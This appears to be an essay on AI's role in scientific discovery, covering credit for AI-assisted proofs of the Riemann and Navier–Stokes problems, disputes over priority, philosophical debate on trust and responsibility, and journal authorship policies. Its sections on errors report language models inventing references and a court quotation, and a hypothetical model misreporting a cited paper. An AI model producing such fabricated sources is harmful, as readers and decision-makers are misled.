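The staff chose the problems, moved resources and made sure that groups heard about one another's results, much as the head of a large laboratory might. The account does not credit them with any of the mathematics in the proof. But moving thousands of agents to one problem meant guessing where a solution could be found, and in this case the guess was right.

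### Grading the four results

Google DeepMind's researchers proposed a scale for results like these in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (February 2026). A letter indicates the degree of autonomy: H for work mainly by people with secondary help from AI, C for collaboration, and A for essentially autonomous work by AI. A number indicates the significance of the mathematics, from 0 (negligible novelty) to 4 (landmark breakthrough). At the time, the researchers claimed nothing above level 2 (publishable research) for their own systems. The Riemann and Navier–Stokes proofs belong at level 4, and the other two results belong at level 3 (major advance) or higher.

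The letters below are a reading of the published accounts, with the most heavily steered result first:

| Result | What people did | What the system did | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge chose the ideas to combine and the setting | Many of the decisive steps | C |
| Navier–Stokes | Staff chose problems, moved agents and passed on insights | Found and formalised the proof | Between C and A |
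| Invariant subspaces | Researchers confirmed the argument and improved the presentation | Found the argument | A |
| 3-SAT (Anthropic) | None in finding the core algorithm, according to Anthropic | Found the core algorithm | A |

A result can look more autonomous because less is known about how people steered it. Navier–Stokes does not get a plain A because OpenAI described its staff's decisions in some detail. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University who spoke to OpenAI before the announcement, says its researchers first told him that the model had only been given the problem statement. During the call, he says, he learned that a whole team had been working on the problem, that they had tried easier problems first, and that Codex had written the prompt they showed him. The first description could have earned the work an A, and the second something nearer C. OpenAI's published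 account is much closer to the second.

Google DeepMind's researchers also proposed publishing a card with each result that records the important exchanges between people and the AI. The card would be more useful than the letter because others could grade the result themselves. A single letter also doesn't show differences between stages. For example, Alpöge steered the beginning of the Riemann work far more than the end.

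A more basic limitation is that the scale compares a system only with the people who used it and leaves out everyone whose work they built on. In the Navier–Stokes case, the most important idea may have come from that earlier work.

### Where the idea of forcing came from

Most researchers hunting for a blowup used computer simulations to find a promising flow and then proved that it really broke down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the alternative to Luis Martínez-Zoroa's doctoral dissertation of 2021, which attacked the problem without computers. By 2023 he and his supervisor, Diego Córdoba, had proved that the Euler equations can blow up under a rough outside force. ("I don't use AI: I have Luis," Córdoba likes to joke.)

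They build the flow from an infinite sequence of layers. Each layer solves the equations without blowing up and needs only a smooth force, but together the layers produce a blowup. The difficulty is that infinitely many smooth forces can add up to a rough one. A simpler example shows how:

½ sin(4x) + ¼ sin(16x) + ⅛ sin(64x) + …

Each term is a smooth wave. The heights ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on add up to 1, so the total stays finite, but the maximum slopes grow as 2, 4, 8 and so on. The sum is too jagged to have a slope anywhere. Winning the prize required arranging the layers so that the total force stayed smooth. Buckmaster and Alpöge did this for the Euler equations, and OpenAI's agents did it for Navier–Stokes.

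The strategy behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution was already in print, but the last step was not. According to the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026), the solution follows a strategy closely related to one suggested by Córdoba, Martínez-Zoroa and Fan Zheng, whom OpenAI's paper cites. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal.

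The last step was still a large one. Buckmaster says progress was slow for most of a year, even with help from several language models, and became fast only in August. The models he and Alpöge used had been improving throughout, which may partly explain the change.

By the test of selection, the important step was choosing this route from the many that mathematicians had tried. Buckmaster says he knew of almost nobody else working on it. He and Alpöge chose it themselves, but it is much less clear who or what chose it at OpenAI.

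### Buckmaster and OpenAI

On 22 August Lean verified Buckmaster and Alpöge's proof that the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force. Buckmaster called the first version Alpöge sent him, which a language model had written, "the most horrendous I have ever read". They planned to spend weeks making it readable. But rumours were spreading, and just before midnight on 7 September they published what they had. Buckmaster apologised that one paper "can only be described as AI slop". OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof 12 hours later.

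Buckmaster's main allegation, according to Scientific American, is that OpenAI already had a team on the problem but concentrated on forcing only after hearing about his work. He also asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on his sessions in Codex, where he and Alpöge had been putting their drafts, and says he got no answer. But he said he was not accusing anyone and did not know whether OpenAI had used his data.

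Authorship is also disputed. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026) reports Buckmaster's allegation that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI pushed to remove Alpöge as an author because Alpöge works for Anthropic. Buckmaster says that when he threatened to go public, the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?" OpenAI says it believed from the rumour that the pair had solved Navier–Stokes too, so it contacted them to offer a joint announcement recognising their priority. Quanta Magazine found that the parties gave different versions of these conversations.

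OpenAI denies using Buckmaster and Alpöge's work. Howlett, in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, quotes Bubeck: "We did not use their prompt or models or proof." Bubeck said OpenAI's model solved the Euler problem by completely different means, though Howlett notes that the Navier–Stokes proof uses a method similar to theirs. OpenAI recognises their priority for the Euler equations with a force. It considers it unlikely, but cannot rule out, that "de-identified data" from their use of its products helped to improve its models.

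Both sides agree that a rumour set off OpenAI's effort. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had heard that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem and was curious whether its own could do the same. The rumour alone was a real influence, because OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing, and spending that much looks far more worthwhile when someone else seems to have succeeded already. Herrmann and Pallez may have been helped in the same way when they improved on FunSearch's bin-packing rule.

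They disagree about whether anything more specific got through. Buckmaster saw the word "forced" as a warning sign because he doubts that a model would arrive at forcing within days from the problem statement alone. His argument is weaker than it sounds because two of the four official statements include a force, and OpenAI says it gave those two to some of its agents. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, where they could have found Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers. However, OpenAI's announcement does not explain how the work got from an Euler blowup without a force to a Navier–Stokes blowup with one, which is the step that made Buckmaster suspicious.

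There are four ways the idea could have reached OpenAI's proof, and more than one of them may have operated:

| Possible route | Evidence for it | What could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Published papers | OpenAI's paper cites them, and the agents could search stored web pages | Records of what the agents read, and when |
| Rumours that reached the staff | OpenAI says a rumour prompted the project, but not that it mentioned forcing | Dated prompts and internal messages |
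| Drafts in Codex, through training | OpenAI cannot rule out some indirect effect | Training the model again without that data |
| The agents' own reasoning | The smooth-force step for Navier–Stokes was not in print | The agents' messages to one another |

Investigators could check some of this. OpenAI says it offered Buckmaster and Alpöge access to all its prompts, and dated prompts would show when the staff first favoured forcing. The agents' messages would be harder to use because the agents sent 2.7 million of them while solving Navier–Stokes, and reading one every second without a break would take a month. Other programs could search the messages, but they might find no trace of the third route, because an agent could produce an idea with no sign that it came from a draft that had slightly changed the model's internal numbers during training.

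Priority disputes between people have similar problems, since a mathematician can forget a remark heard at a conference and later have the same idea. But investigators can ask the mathematician who else was there. In the model's case, they would need access to the model and its training data, which only OpenAI has. The European Mathematical Society calls it a "major problem" that the model is not generally accessible.

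Neither side in this dispute asked for anything on the model's behalf. Buckmaster wanted recognition for himself, Alpöge and the two Spanish mathematicians, and OpenAI claimed priority for a proof that it published under its own name. Yet OpenAI's denial that it had seen the rival work covers both "the researchers and the agents". The company would not need to say this about a microscope, but a language model that has seen an idea can pass it on, as a colleague could. The model is therefore a possible route for unacknowledged borrowing, though this doesn't make it a colleague, since Farrell and colleagues would expect the same of a cultural technology.

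### The Fields Medallists' letter

Three days after OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 Fields Medalists, including himself, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that language models can now solve major problems in many areas. But they object that AI companies treat famous problems as benchmarks, whereas mathematicians value a solution chiefly for the understanding that comes with it. A proof used to be a reliable sign of new insight, and mathematicians would spend years discussing and simplifying it until a student could learn it from a textbook.

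The declaration argues that this process breaks down when companies rush to announce solutions, because they leave no time to isolate the new ideas or cite the people whose work led to them. This raises "severe attribution and plagiarism questions". The declaration doesn't mention OpenAI or Buckmaster, but the complaint fits the Navier–Stokes case well. It also fits Buckmaster and Alpöge's own papers, as Buckmaster admitted when he apologised for them.

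The 25 signatories are willing to credit AI with ideas. They write of "AI-conceived ideas", which they think would never become "fully alive" without mathematicians to develop them and connect them with the rest of the subject. They also say that the effect on mathematics will depend largely on the people who control the technology.

The signatories include people who had welcomed AI. Howlett notes in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion* that Tao had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier. More than 7,000 people had signed by 18 September, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026).

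Timothy Gowers, another Fields Medallist, agrees in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026) that there is a crisis and that people learn a great deal by working on problems, even ones they fail to solve. At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem by taking differences between powers. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 have differences 7, 19, 37; those have differences 12, 18; and the last difference is 6. He found that after n rounds, the differences between nth powers are always n! (here 3 × 2 × 1), and he later understood the theory much better because he had played with it himself.

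But Gowers rejects the claim that solving problems is only a means to understanding. He says some mathematicians want understanding mainly because it helps them solve problems, and that there is nothing wrong with that. The disagreement affects how much a model can be said to have contributed. OpenAI's agents did what was needed for someone who mainly wants to know whether a fluid can blow up, but much of the work remained for someone who wants to know why.

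Gowers also has a group at Cambridge that tries to get computers to prove interesting theorems by copying how people find proofs. He concedes that language models can now prove such theorems without the group's insights. This means developers have built systems that find proofs without first working out how mathematicians find them, which makes it harder to say that the developers supplied the method.

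Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but thinks the declaration's objections "will not age well". He compares AI proofs with the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof spans thousands of pages and can't be fully absorbed by any one person. He says it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI system produces, as it already does for some human work. The comparison is fair with regard to understanding, but it is a weaker response to the complaint about attribution, because the papers in that classification have named authors who can say what they borrowed.

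### Tool, solver or start-up

Reporters described the result before anyone had established who contributed what. The Associated Press wrote that Alpöge said he had solved the problem "with the help of the company's AI tool Claude", and called the result "his discovery". TechSpot's headline, *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026), doesn't mention a mathematician. Mowshowitz's title names both Claude and Alpöge, in that order. Alpöge's own account best supports Mowshowitz's version, because he describes a plan that was largely his own, with Claude supplying most of the steps.

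Headlines about Navier–Stokes also left people out. Conover's (2026) headline, *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, made AI the subject, as did Quanta Magazine's, though the line under Quanta's headline credits "Mathematicians at OpenAI". Howlett's first report says that this was only the second time "someone" had solved a Millennium Prize problem, and that the solver was "an artificial intelligence (AI) start-up". None of these headlines mentions Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa. Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta Magazine that he was very happy for Buckmaster, but that "it would have been nice to do this ourselves".

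## Who may be trusted and who answers for errors

Mathematicians can accept the Riemann proof without reading all of it, because Lean checked every line and they know how Lean works. Most claims in biology have no such check. When a research agent reports that blocking a protein reduces scarring in the liver, a scientist has to repeat the work or rely on the report.

Scientists often rely on things they haven't checked, usually for one of two reasons. They rely on a thermometer because its makers calibrated it and somebody knows how it works. They believe a colleague's claim because the colleague vouches for it and can say what supports it. Duede (2022) argues in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that neither reason applies to deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind AlphaFold and language models.

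### Neither a Geiger counter nor an expert

A Geiger counter detects radiation through a chain of physical causes. A charged particle passes through a gas in a strong electric field and frees an electron, which frees more electrons, until there is enough charge to measure. People can rely on the counter without understanding it. Seventeenth-century astronomers couldn't explain how a lens magnifies, yet Galileo kept improving his telescopes. Duede thinks it was reasonable for them to rely on telescopes because the objects they observed caused what they saw. A model's output has no such direct link to the world, since it is a mathematical function of its input.

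A computer simulation has no such link either, but people designed its procedure. A simulation of a double pendulum, for example, uses numerical methods that mathematicians can justify, and they know when those methods fail. Someone could do a deep learning model's arithmetic by hand and still not know what general rules the arithmetic carries out, if any, so they couldn't say when the model would go wrong.

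The comparison with experts fails for a similar reason. A physicist who can't follow a proof may accept the theorem because the mathematician is reputable and other specialists have reviewed the work. Duede argues that this is acceptable only because somebody can inspect the proof. Even if a model has reasons for its output, nobody can inspect them. Some techniques estimate how the output would change if the input were slightly different, but scientists don't learn why a colleague believes something by estimating how the colleague would answer another question.

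That leaves the model's track record, which Duede considers insufficient by itself. Engineers test a model on examples they kept out of its training, but these usually come from the same source as the training examples. Suppose a model is right in 99 per cent of familiar cases and 60 per cent of unusual ones. If 5 per cent of the test cases are unusual, it scores 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.60, or about 97 per cent. In a new project where half the cases are unusual, its accuracy drops to about 80 per cent, and nobody could have predicted this from the test score.

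Duede still thinks scientists can be justified in relying on such models. They will need new kinds of reasons, which come from observing and experimenting on the model, much as they would on a cell.

The argument concerns models that classify and predict, and it applies only partly to language models. A language model can write out a proof, cite a paper or supply the code for an analysis, all of which a reader can inspect. Duede also accepts that opacity is harmless when someone verifies the output independently, as experimenters did with Co-Scientist's NLRP3 hypothesis. The difficulty is greatest when a scientist uses a system's finding without looking at the support for it.

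### Koskinen's argument about trust

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, starts from the way scientists depend on one another. She uses a distinction from the philosopher Annette Baier: reliance can only be disappointed, whereas trust can be betrayed. A shelf that collapses disappoints its owner. A colleague who invents data betrays the rest of the team. Her argument runs as follows:

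1. Modern research depends on work that no single scientist can check in full.
2. This is acceptable only if scientists have good grounds to trust someone who can take informed responsibility for the work.
3. With an ordinary instrument, they can trust the people who designed it, just as someone crossing a bridge trusts its engineers.
4. Nobody, including the developers, can know everything relevant about how a deep learning system reaches its results.
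5. So nobody can take informed responsibility for those results, and the system can't take responsibility for itself.

Koskinen concludes that philosophers have no satisfactory account of why science that uses such systems deserves trust. She gives the example of a small printed patch that makes image classifiers label almost any scene a toaster. A scientist would notice a seagull labelled as a toaster, but might miss a subtler mistake. Classification can also involve value judgements. Someone who decides when an unclear scan counts as diseased is weighing missed cases against false alarms, and colleagues can ask that person to defend the choice.

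She also considers whether a scientist and an AI system could form a single agent, with the scientist answering for both. People don't monitor the workings of their own memory, so perhaps they don't need to monitor a tool that has become part of their thinking. But a scientist who uses a microscope without thinking about it can stop and explain how it works, or find someone who can, while nobody can explain how an opaque system works. Like Duede, Koskinen exempts systems that only suggest hypotheses for people to test by other means.

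Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, replies that full understanding is too strict a requirement. The parents of a three-year-old often don't know why he acts as he does, but they still answer for the damage he causes. Researchers don't fully understand their own minds either, so on Koskinen's test nobody could answer even for their own conclusions. Peters thinks it is enough that developers can design, monitor and control a system so that it follows accepted procedures and works reliably.

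The example of the child shows less than it seems to, because parents may have to pay for a window their child breaks, but nobody assumes they vouch for what the child says. Koskinen similarly answered that developers may be morally and sometimes legally responsible for a tool without being able to take informed responsibility for its results.

The point about researchers' minds is harder to answer. In a second reply, Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, describes a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She justifies the diagnosis by pointing to the plaques, her training on thousands of scans and her record of accuracy. Her colleagues accept this, although she may not be aware of everything that influenced her. Developers can offer a similar justification for a system's output. If a technique highlights the part of a scan that supposedly mattered, they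 can cover that part and see whether the system's performance falls. Peters adds that trust and responsibility come in degrees.

Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, uses AlphaFold2 as a counterexample to Koskinen. On Ortmann's view, scientists may rely on an opaque system if trustworthy researchers have tested it and found it reliable for the task. Scientists still have to trust other people, but they trust those who tested the system rather than those who understand it.

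Ortmann's answer works well for AlphaFold2, which does one kind of task and whose predictions researchers can compare with measured structures. It is harder to apply to a language model, which answers questions about almost anything. A good score in liver biology is weak evidence of accuracy in geology, and developers often replace a model within months, so someone has to repeat the tests.

### Whether a model can testify

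Parents who hear from a nurse that their child's temperature is 38.2 °C have her word for it, while parents who read the number on a thermometer have only a reading. A chatbot's reply looks more like the nurse's statement, but *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026) points out that most concepts philosophers use for such cases assume a human speaker.

Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, discuss an objection from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg. A person who says the clinic is open vouches for that claim, whereas a thermometer's makers may vouch for its general reliability but not for a particular reading. Freiman and Miller reply that people, too, sometimes relay a message without vouching for it. In their example, a policeman's question about his wife passes through a paperboy, a woman hanging out laundry and a neighbour, and the answer "She's fine"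 comes back the same way. Only the wife vouches for that answer.

Freiman and Miller use the term *quasi-testimony* for a machine's words when its makers designed it to sound sufficiently like a person testifying and its output meets standards similar to those for testimony. An automated airport announcement qualifies. Language models sound far more like people than the announcement does, but they less clearly meet the standards, because nobody at the developer chose the chatbot's sentence in the way that the airport arranged for a particular flight's gate to be announced. Freiman and Miller also wrote that machines, unlike people, could not easily switch between contexts, but that difference has largely disappeared.

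Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, deny that machines can testify. They follow the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting something means committing yourself to defend it and act accordingly. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire but makes no move to leave hasn't grasped what the words commit a speaker to. Brandom's other example is a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red!" at red things. A listener can learn from the squawk that something red is present, but the parrot has made no claim it could defend. Sparrow and Flenady think a model's output is in the same position until a person vouches for it. If someone challenges that person, "the machine said so" is an excuse and doesn't justify the claim.

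This argument is convincing about who has to answer a challenge, but less convincing about evidence. If the parrot is right 99 times in 100, its squawk is a good reason to expect something red, whoever vouches for it. Sparrow and Flenady allow a person of sound judgement to vouch for a machine after observing its reliability, without fully explaining how it works, which in practice is close to Ortmann's position.

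Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, suggests looking at the reader instead of the machine. Someone who keeps a clock ten minutes fast sees 1:55 and concludes that it is 1:45. The clock is useful because its error is always the same. A translator can use ChatGPT similarly after learning which technical terms it usually gets wrong. Both treat the source as an instrument. A reader who simply believes the model's output treats the model as a testifier, so the result depends on how reliable the model is and how well the reader can spot errors.

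Iizuka puts this in a formula. Let *a* be the probability that a statement from the model is true, and *b* the probability that the reader judges it correctly, whether it is true or false. The probability that a statement the reader believes is true is

ab / [ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)].

With *a* at 0.6 and *b* at 0.9, this comes to about 93 per cent, so a good judge can learn a lot from a poor source. But Rathkopf (2025), in *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, describes hallucinations as errors that are superficially plausible. If such errors reduce *b* to 0.6, the figure falls to 69 per cent. If *b* is 0.5, the reader is only guessing, and the figure is 60 per cent, the same as for believing everything. Readers can therefore use a model most safely in their own field, although they need it least there.

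### The responsibility gap

Traditionally, the maker or operator of a machine is responsible for what it does. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the computer scientist Andreas Matthias argued that neither can predict the behaviour of a machine that learns, so it is unfair to hold them responsible. He concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody answers for some of the harm they cause.

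The usual reply is that whoever chooses to rely on a system answers for it. Sparrow and Flenady quote two defenders of this view. Carissa Véliz writes that "moral agents are fully responsible for the tools they create and use". Joanna Bryson says that a tool's operator is ordinarily at fault for the damage it causes and gets the credit for its benefits, though the manufacturer may be at fault if the tool is defective.

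The reply is right that people can be responsible for outcomes they couldn't predict in detail. Someone who throws bottles off a roof can't know whom the bottles will hit, but knows they may hit somebody. Similarly, a scientist may know that some of a model's statements will be false without being able to predict which ones.

The reply is weaker when the person had little choice. A doctoral student whose supervisor requires a certain system has not chosen to rely on it in the way the supervisor has. People also expect an account of what happened after a failure, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that this becomes harder to give as systems become more complex. Somebody may therefore be responsible even though nobody can find out who.

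### A trial that fails

Suppose a researcher asks a language model for a new treatment for liver scarring. The answer includes an existing drug and a claim that the protein this drug blocks is active in scarred human livers. The cited paper found this only in mice. The researcher doesn't open the paper, the head of the laboratory approves the project, and the drug works in mice. A journal publishes the result and repeats the claim about human livers. A hospital then gives the drug to 200 patients, and it does nothing, because human livers barely make the protein.

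Most drugs that enter clinical trials fail, so the failure alone doesn't show that anyone did anything wrong. If the evidence had been good and the hypothesis had simply turned out false, there would be nobody to blame and no responsibility gap either. In this case, however, there was a mistake to find:

| Who | What they could have done | What they could not have known |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Opened the cited paper | That this particular sentence was wrong |
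| The laboratory head | Asked who had checked the evidence, or required a test on human tissue | What had led the model to its claim |
| The developer | Measured how often the model misreports papers, and published the rate | That it would do so in this project |
| The journal | Asked a reviewer to check the references that mattered most | That a model had supplied the claim, if the authors didn't say so |

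Matthias's argument excuses people from knowing what is in the right-hand column, but not from doing the checks in the middle column, because none of those checks required predicting the model's output. The user is most responsible, because they put the claim forward without a check that would have taken a few minutes. The laboratory head is responsible for letting unchecked claims through.

A developer's responsibility depends largely on what it knew and what it told users. Google DeepMind, for example, states that Co-Scientist's users are responsible for their own decisions. Such a statement may affect who is liable, but the developer still has a duty to report a known weakness. Peters objects to Koskinen's argument partly because it could give developers an excuse. If nobody can take full responsibility for an opaque system, then the company that chose to build and sell it can't either.

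The journal is less able to vouch for a paper than its readers may assume. Lee (2026), in *Critically Engaged Pragmatism*, describes a crisis in peer-review capacity and warns that scientists have a history of using marks of credibility for purposes they don't suit. Publication usually means that a few reviewers found a paper sound enough to print. The hospital would make the mistake Lee describes if it took publication to mean that someone had checked every reference.

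Four checks can be worse than one if each person relies on the others. Suppose the user would catch the error with probability 0.6, the laboratory head and the developer with probability 0.3 each, and the journal with probability 0.2. If the checks are independent, the error gets past all four with probability 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 16 per cent. If everyone is half as likely to catch it because they expect the others to, the figure rises to about 46 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for a careful user working alone.

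The case would be harder if the model had instead wrongly predicted the shape of the drug's target, because nobody could have found that mistake by reading. Zakharova (2024), in *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science*, notes that researchers mostly use AlphaFold's predictions in further modelling without testing them, for example in drug discovery, and that experiments come much later. Sparrow and Flenady worry about blaming people for claims they had no means of verifying. That worry is fair for the researcher who used the prediction, but someone still decided to give patients a drug before anyone had tested it. That decision was as much under human control as any other in medicine. The patients suffer much of the harm, and they had no say in whether to rely on the model.

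### More blame than credit

Bryson gives the operator of a tool both the blame for damage and the credit for benefits. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry*, argue that users of language models can deserve more blame for bad results than credit for good ones. People usually earn credit for good work through skill and effort. A user who gets an excellent paragraph from a short prompt has shown little of either and so deserves less credit than someone who wrote it unaided. But carelessness is enough to earn blame, so if the paragraph contains a harmful falsehood, the user may deserve all the blame for passing it on.

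The same is true without AI. Someone earns little credit for forwarding a colleague's brilliant analysis but can be fully to blame for forwarding a libel. Language models change how often people are in this position.

Bell Burnell's defence of her supervisor's Nobel Prize supports the opposite conclusion. By her reasoning, a scientist who would have taken the blame for a model's bad hypothesis has earned some credit for a good one. But that credit is for taking a risk, not for having the idea. The scientist can earn more credit by checking the model's claims and designing a test. The gap between blame and credit is therefore greatest for users who copy an answer without checking it.

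*Credit and blame for AI-generated content* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. Participants judged a person who had produced something beneficial or harmful with a standard language model, with a model personalised on that person's earlier writing, or without AI. They generally gave more credit to users of the personalised model than to users of the standard one. The type of model made no significant difference to blame, with a partial exception among Chinese participants. British participants blamed people more for harmful content produced with either model than for harmful content produced without AI.

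This supports part of the argument. Credit depended on how much of the user's own work had gone into the model, while blame mostly didn't. But the participants were members of the public, and scientists may judge one another's findings differently.

If scientists do judge in the same way, the asymmetry gives users a reason to hide a model's contribution. Users who admitted that an idea came from a model would get less credit for it, but no less blame if it turned out to be wrong. Journals that hold authors accountable for everything in a paper settle who is to blame but don't remove this incentive.

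### Errors in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found published papers that already solved them. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website listing the problems, called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Weil deleted the post. Sébastien Bubeck, who had also publicised the work, acknowledged that the model had found only existing solutions.

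The model had done a useful literature search and people described it wrongly, so there was no responsibility gap here. The mistake mainly embarrassed OpenAI, but the mathematicians who had solved the problems also briefly lost credit for their work. Bloom, who had no part in the claim, had to correct it.

Invented references are more like the error in the imagined trial, because the false statement usually comes from the model. In January 2026 GPTZero, which makes software for detecting AI-written text, reported at least 100 invented references in about 50 (roughly 1%) of the 4,841 papers it had scanned from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. All of these papers had passed peer review. GPTZero has a commercial interest in finding such errors, but anyone can check whether a cited paper exists.

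The conference's organisers replied that wrong references don't necessarily invalidate the rest of a paper. They are right, since an experiment can be sound even if the authors cite a paper that doesn't exist. But the authors vouched for a source they can't have read, which is a reason to check their other claims. Much of the harm falls on readers who search for the missing papers, and on researchers whose real work the authors could have cited.

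In October 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte agreed to repay part of its fee for a report on Australia's welfare system, which it had written for the federal government under a contract worth about 440,000 Australian dollars. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, had noticed that the report cited works that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, in which it disclosed that it had used a language model. The government could claim a refund because it had a contract with Deloitte, but people who read a paper with invented references have no such contract with its authors.

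## Authorship and prizes

Readers use a paper's author list to learn whom to ask about a mistake and whom to admire, hire or fund. One list can serve both purposes when the people who did the work can also answer for it, but a language model may do much of the work without being able to answer for any of it.

### What credit is for

Credit rewards scientists for their work and gives them a reason to do more and publish it promptly. It also helps funders, employers and colleagues decide whom to support or consult. A name on a paper also identifies someone who will answer for the result.

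Rewarding a model with authorship makes little sense, since nobody knows of any way that being named benefits it. Training with rewards does change what models do, but engineers supply those rewards and do not base them on journal credits. A byline would, however, give the developer free advertising, and a company whose sales rise when its model is named as an author has a reason to exaggerate what the model did. A model also cannot take responsibility for the result by, for example, apologising to a hospital or repaying a grant.

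Crediting models is more promising as a way to guide other people. Duede and Friedman point out that when scientists credit someone with the skilful use of their abilities, they signal that this particular scientist, and not just the method, deserves more investment and attention. A similar signal about models would be useful, because if a model has proposed several drug targets that held up, other laboratories will want to know which version it was and how people prompted it. They can also act on this information more easily than on similar information about a person, since they can all use the same model at once but only one of them can hire a particular postdoc. But the information goes out of date when the developer replaces the model.

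Leaving the model out also distorts the signal about people. Suppose one scientist in ten is exceptionally good at thinking of hypotheses and has a striking one in a given year with probability 0.5, while the others do so with probability 0.05. When a funder sees a striking hypothesis, the probability that its author is exceptional is

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 53 per cent.

If all the scientists use a model that independently supplies a striking hypothesis with probability 0.4, and they present its hypotheses as their own, the exceptional scientists will have something striking to publish with probability 0.70 and the others with probability 0.43. The funder's figure then drops to about 15 per cent. If everyone discloses which hypotheses came from the model, the funder can set those aside, and the figure for the remaining hypotheses returns to 53 per cent.

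Mathematicians may already have this problem. Yates (2026) argues in *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* that they need to rethink how they reward expertise, and that people should be central to judging which questions and answers matter. When proofs are plentiful, producing one is weaker evidence of a mathematician's ability, and the quality of their questions may matter more.

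### The current rules

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) has one of the most detailed definitions of an author. According to ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors*, an author must meet four conditions:

1. *Contribution*: they did a substantial part of conceiving or designing the work, or of gathering, analysing or interpreting its data.
2. *Writing*: they drafted the paper or reviewed its intellectual content critically.
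3. *Approval*: they approved the version that the journal will publish.
4. *Accountability*: they agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work, by making sure that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

ICMJE says that chatbots should not be authors because they cannot be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. ICMJE (2026) expanded its guidance on AI in January with a new section, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, which tells authors not to list AI as an author or cite it as one, and to disclose which tool they used and for what purpose. Authors should report AI help with writing in the acknowledgements, and help with data collection or analysis in the methods.

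The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on misconduct, takes the same position. COPE (2023) says that AI tools cannot take responsibility for a paper, and adds that they cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright and licences because they are not legal entities.

Springer Nature, which owns *Nature*, sorts uses of AI by risk. Under *Springer Nature journal policies* (August 2026), authors may freely use a model to polish their language. They may also use it to suggest experimental approaches or look for patterns in data if they check the output and disclose what they did. They may not list a model as an author or present its hypotheses as a person's. The publisher's *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* explains that "AI is a tool and cannot be held accountable." Authors who have used generative AI should add an AI Use Declaration accepting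 full accountability.

The *Science* journals began with a much stricter rule, a ban on all AI-written text, but reversed it in November 2023, according to Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* (2023). Authors may now use AI in their research or writing if they disclose this in the cover letter and the acknowledgements, but a model still cannot be an author.

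arXiv, the repository where many scientists post papers before peer review, also keeps language models off the byline. Everyone who signs a paper there takes full responsibility for its contents, however they produced them. In May 2026 the repository added a penalty. 404 Media reported that authors who submit obviously AI-generated work will face a one-year ban.

Penalties for hiding a model's role may matter more than the rule about bylines, because few people try to list a model as an author, while many have a reason not to mention it. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* reports that COPE now recommends retracting papers for undisclosed AI involvement, as well as for fraud and fictitious authorship. But journals have to detect the involvement first, and *From policing authors to stewarding science* (Abulibdeh, Arslan and colleagues,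 2026) found that most scientific journals have adopted AI policies but concentrate on authorship and disclosure, with critical gaps in enforcement, peer review and data integrity.

### The argument from accountability

All these bodies argue in much the same way that a model can't be an author because it can't be accountable for the work, as an author must be. The Royal Society's *Use of Artificial intelligence (AI) and AI-assisted technologies* states this argument in terms of responsibilities and tasks that only people can perform.

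COPE's point that models are not legal entities adds little to this. Legislatures can create new legal entities, as they did with companies, and a model that could hold a copyright would be no better at answering for a mistake. COPE's point about conflicts of interest is more practical. If Claude helps write a paper comparing Claude with Gemini, a person has to declare the obvious conflict.

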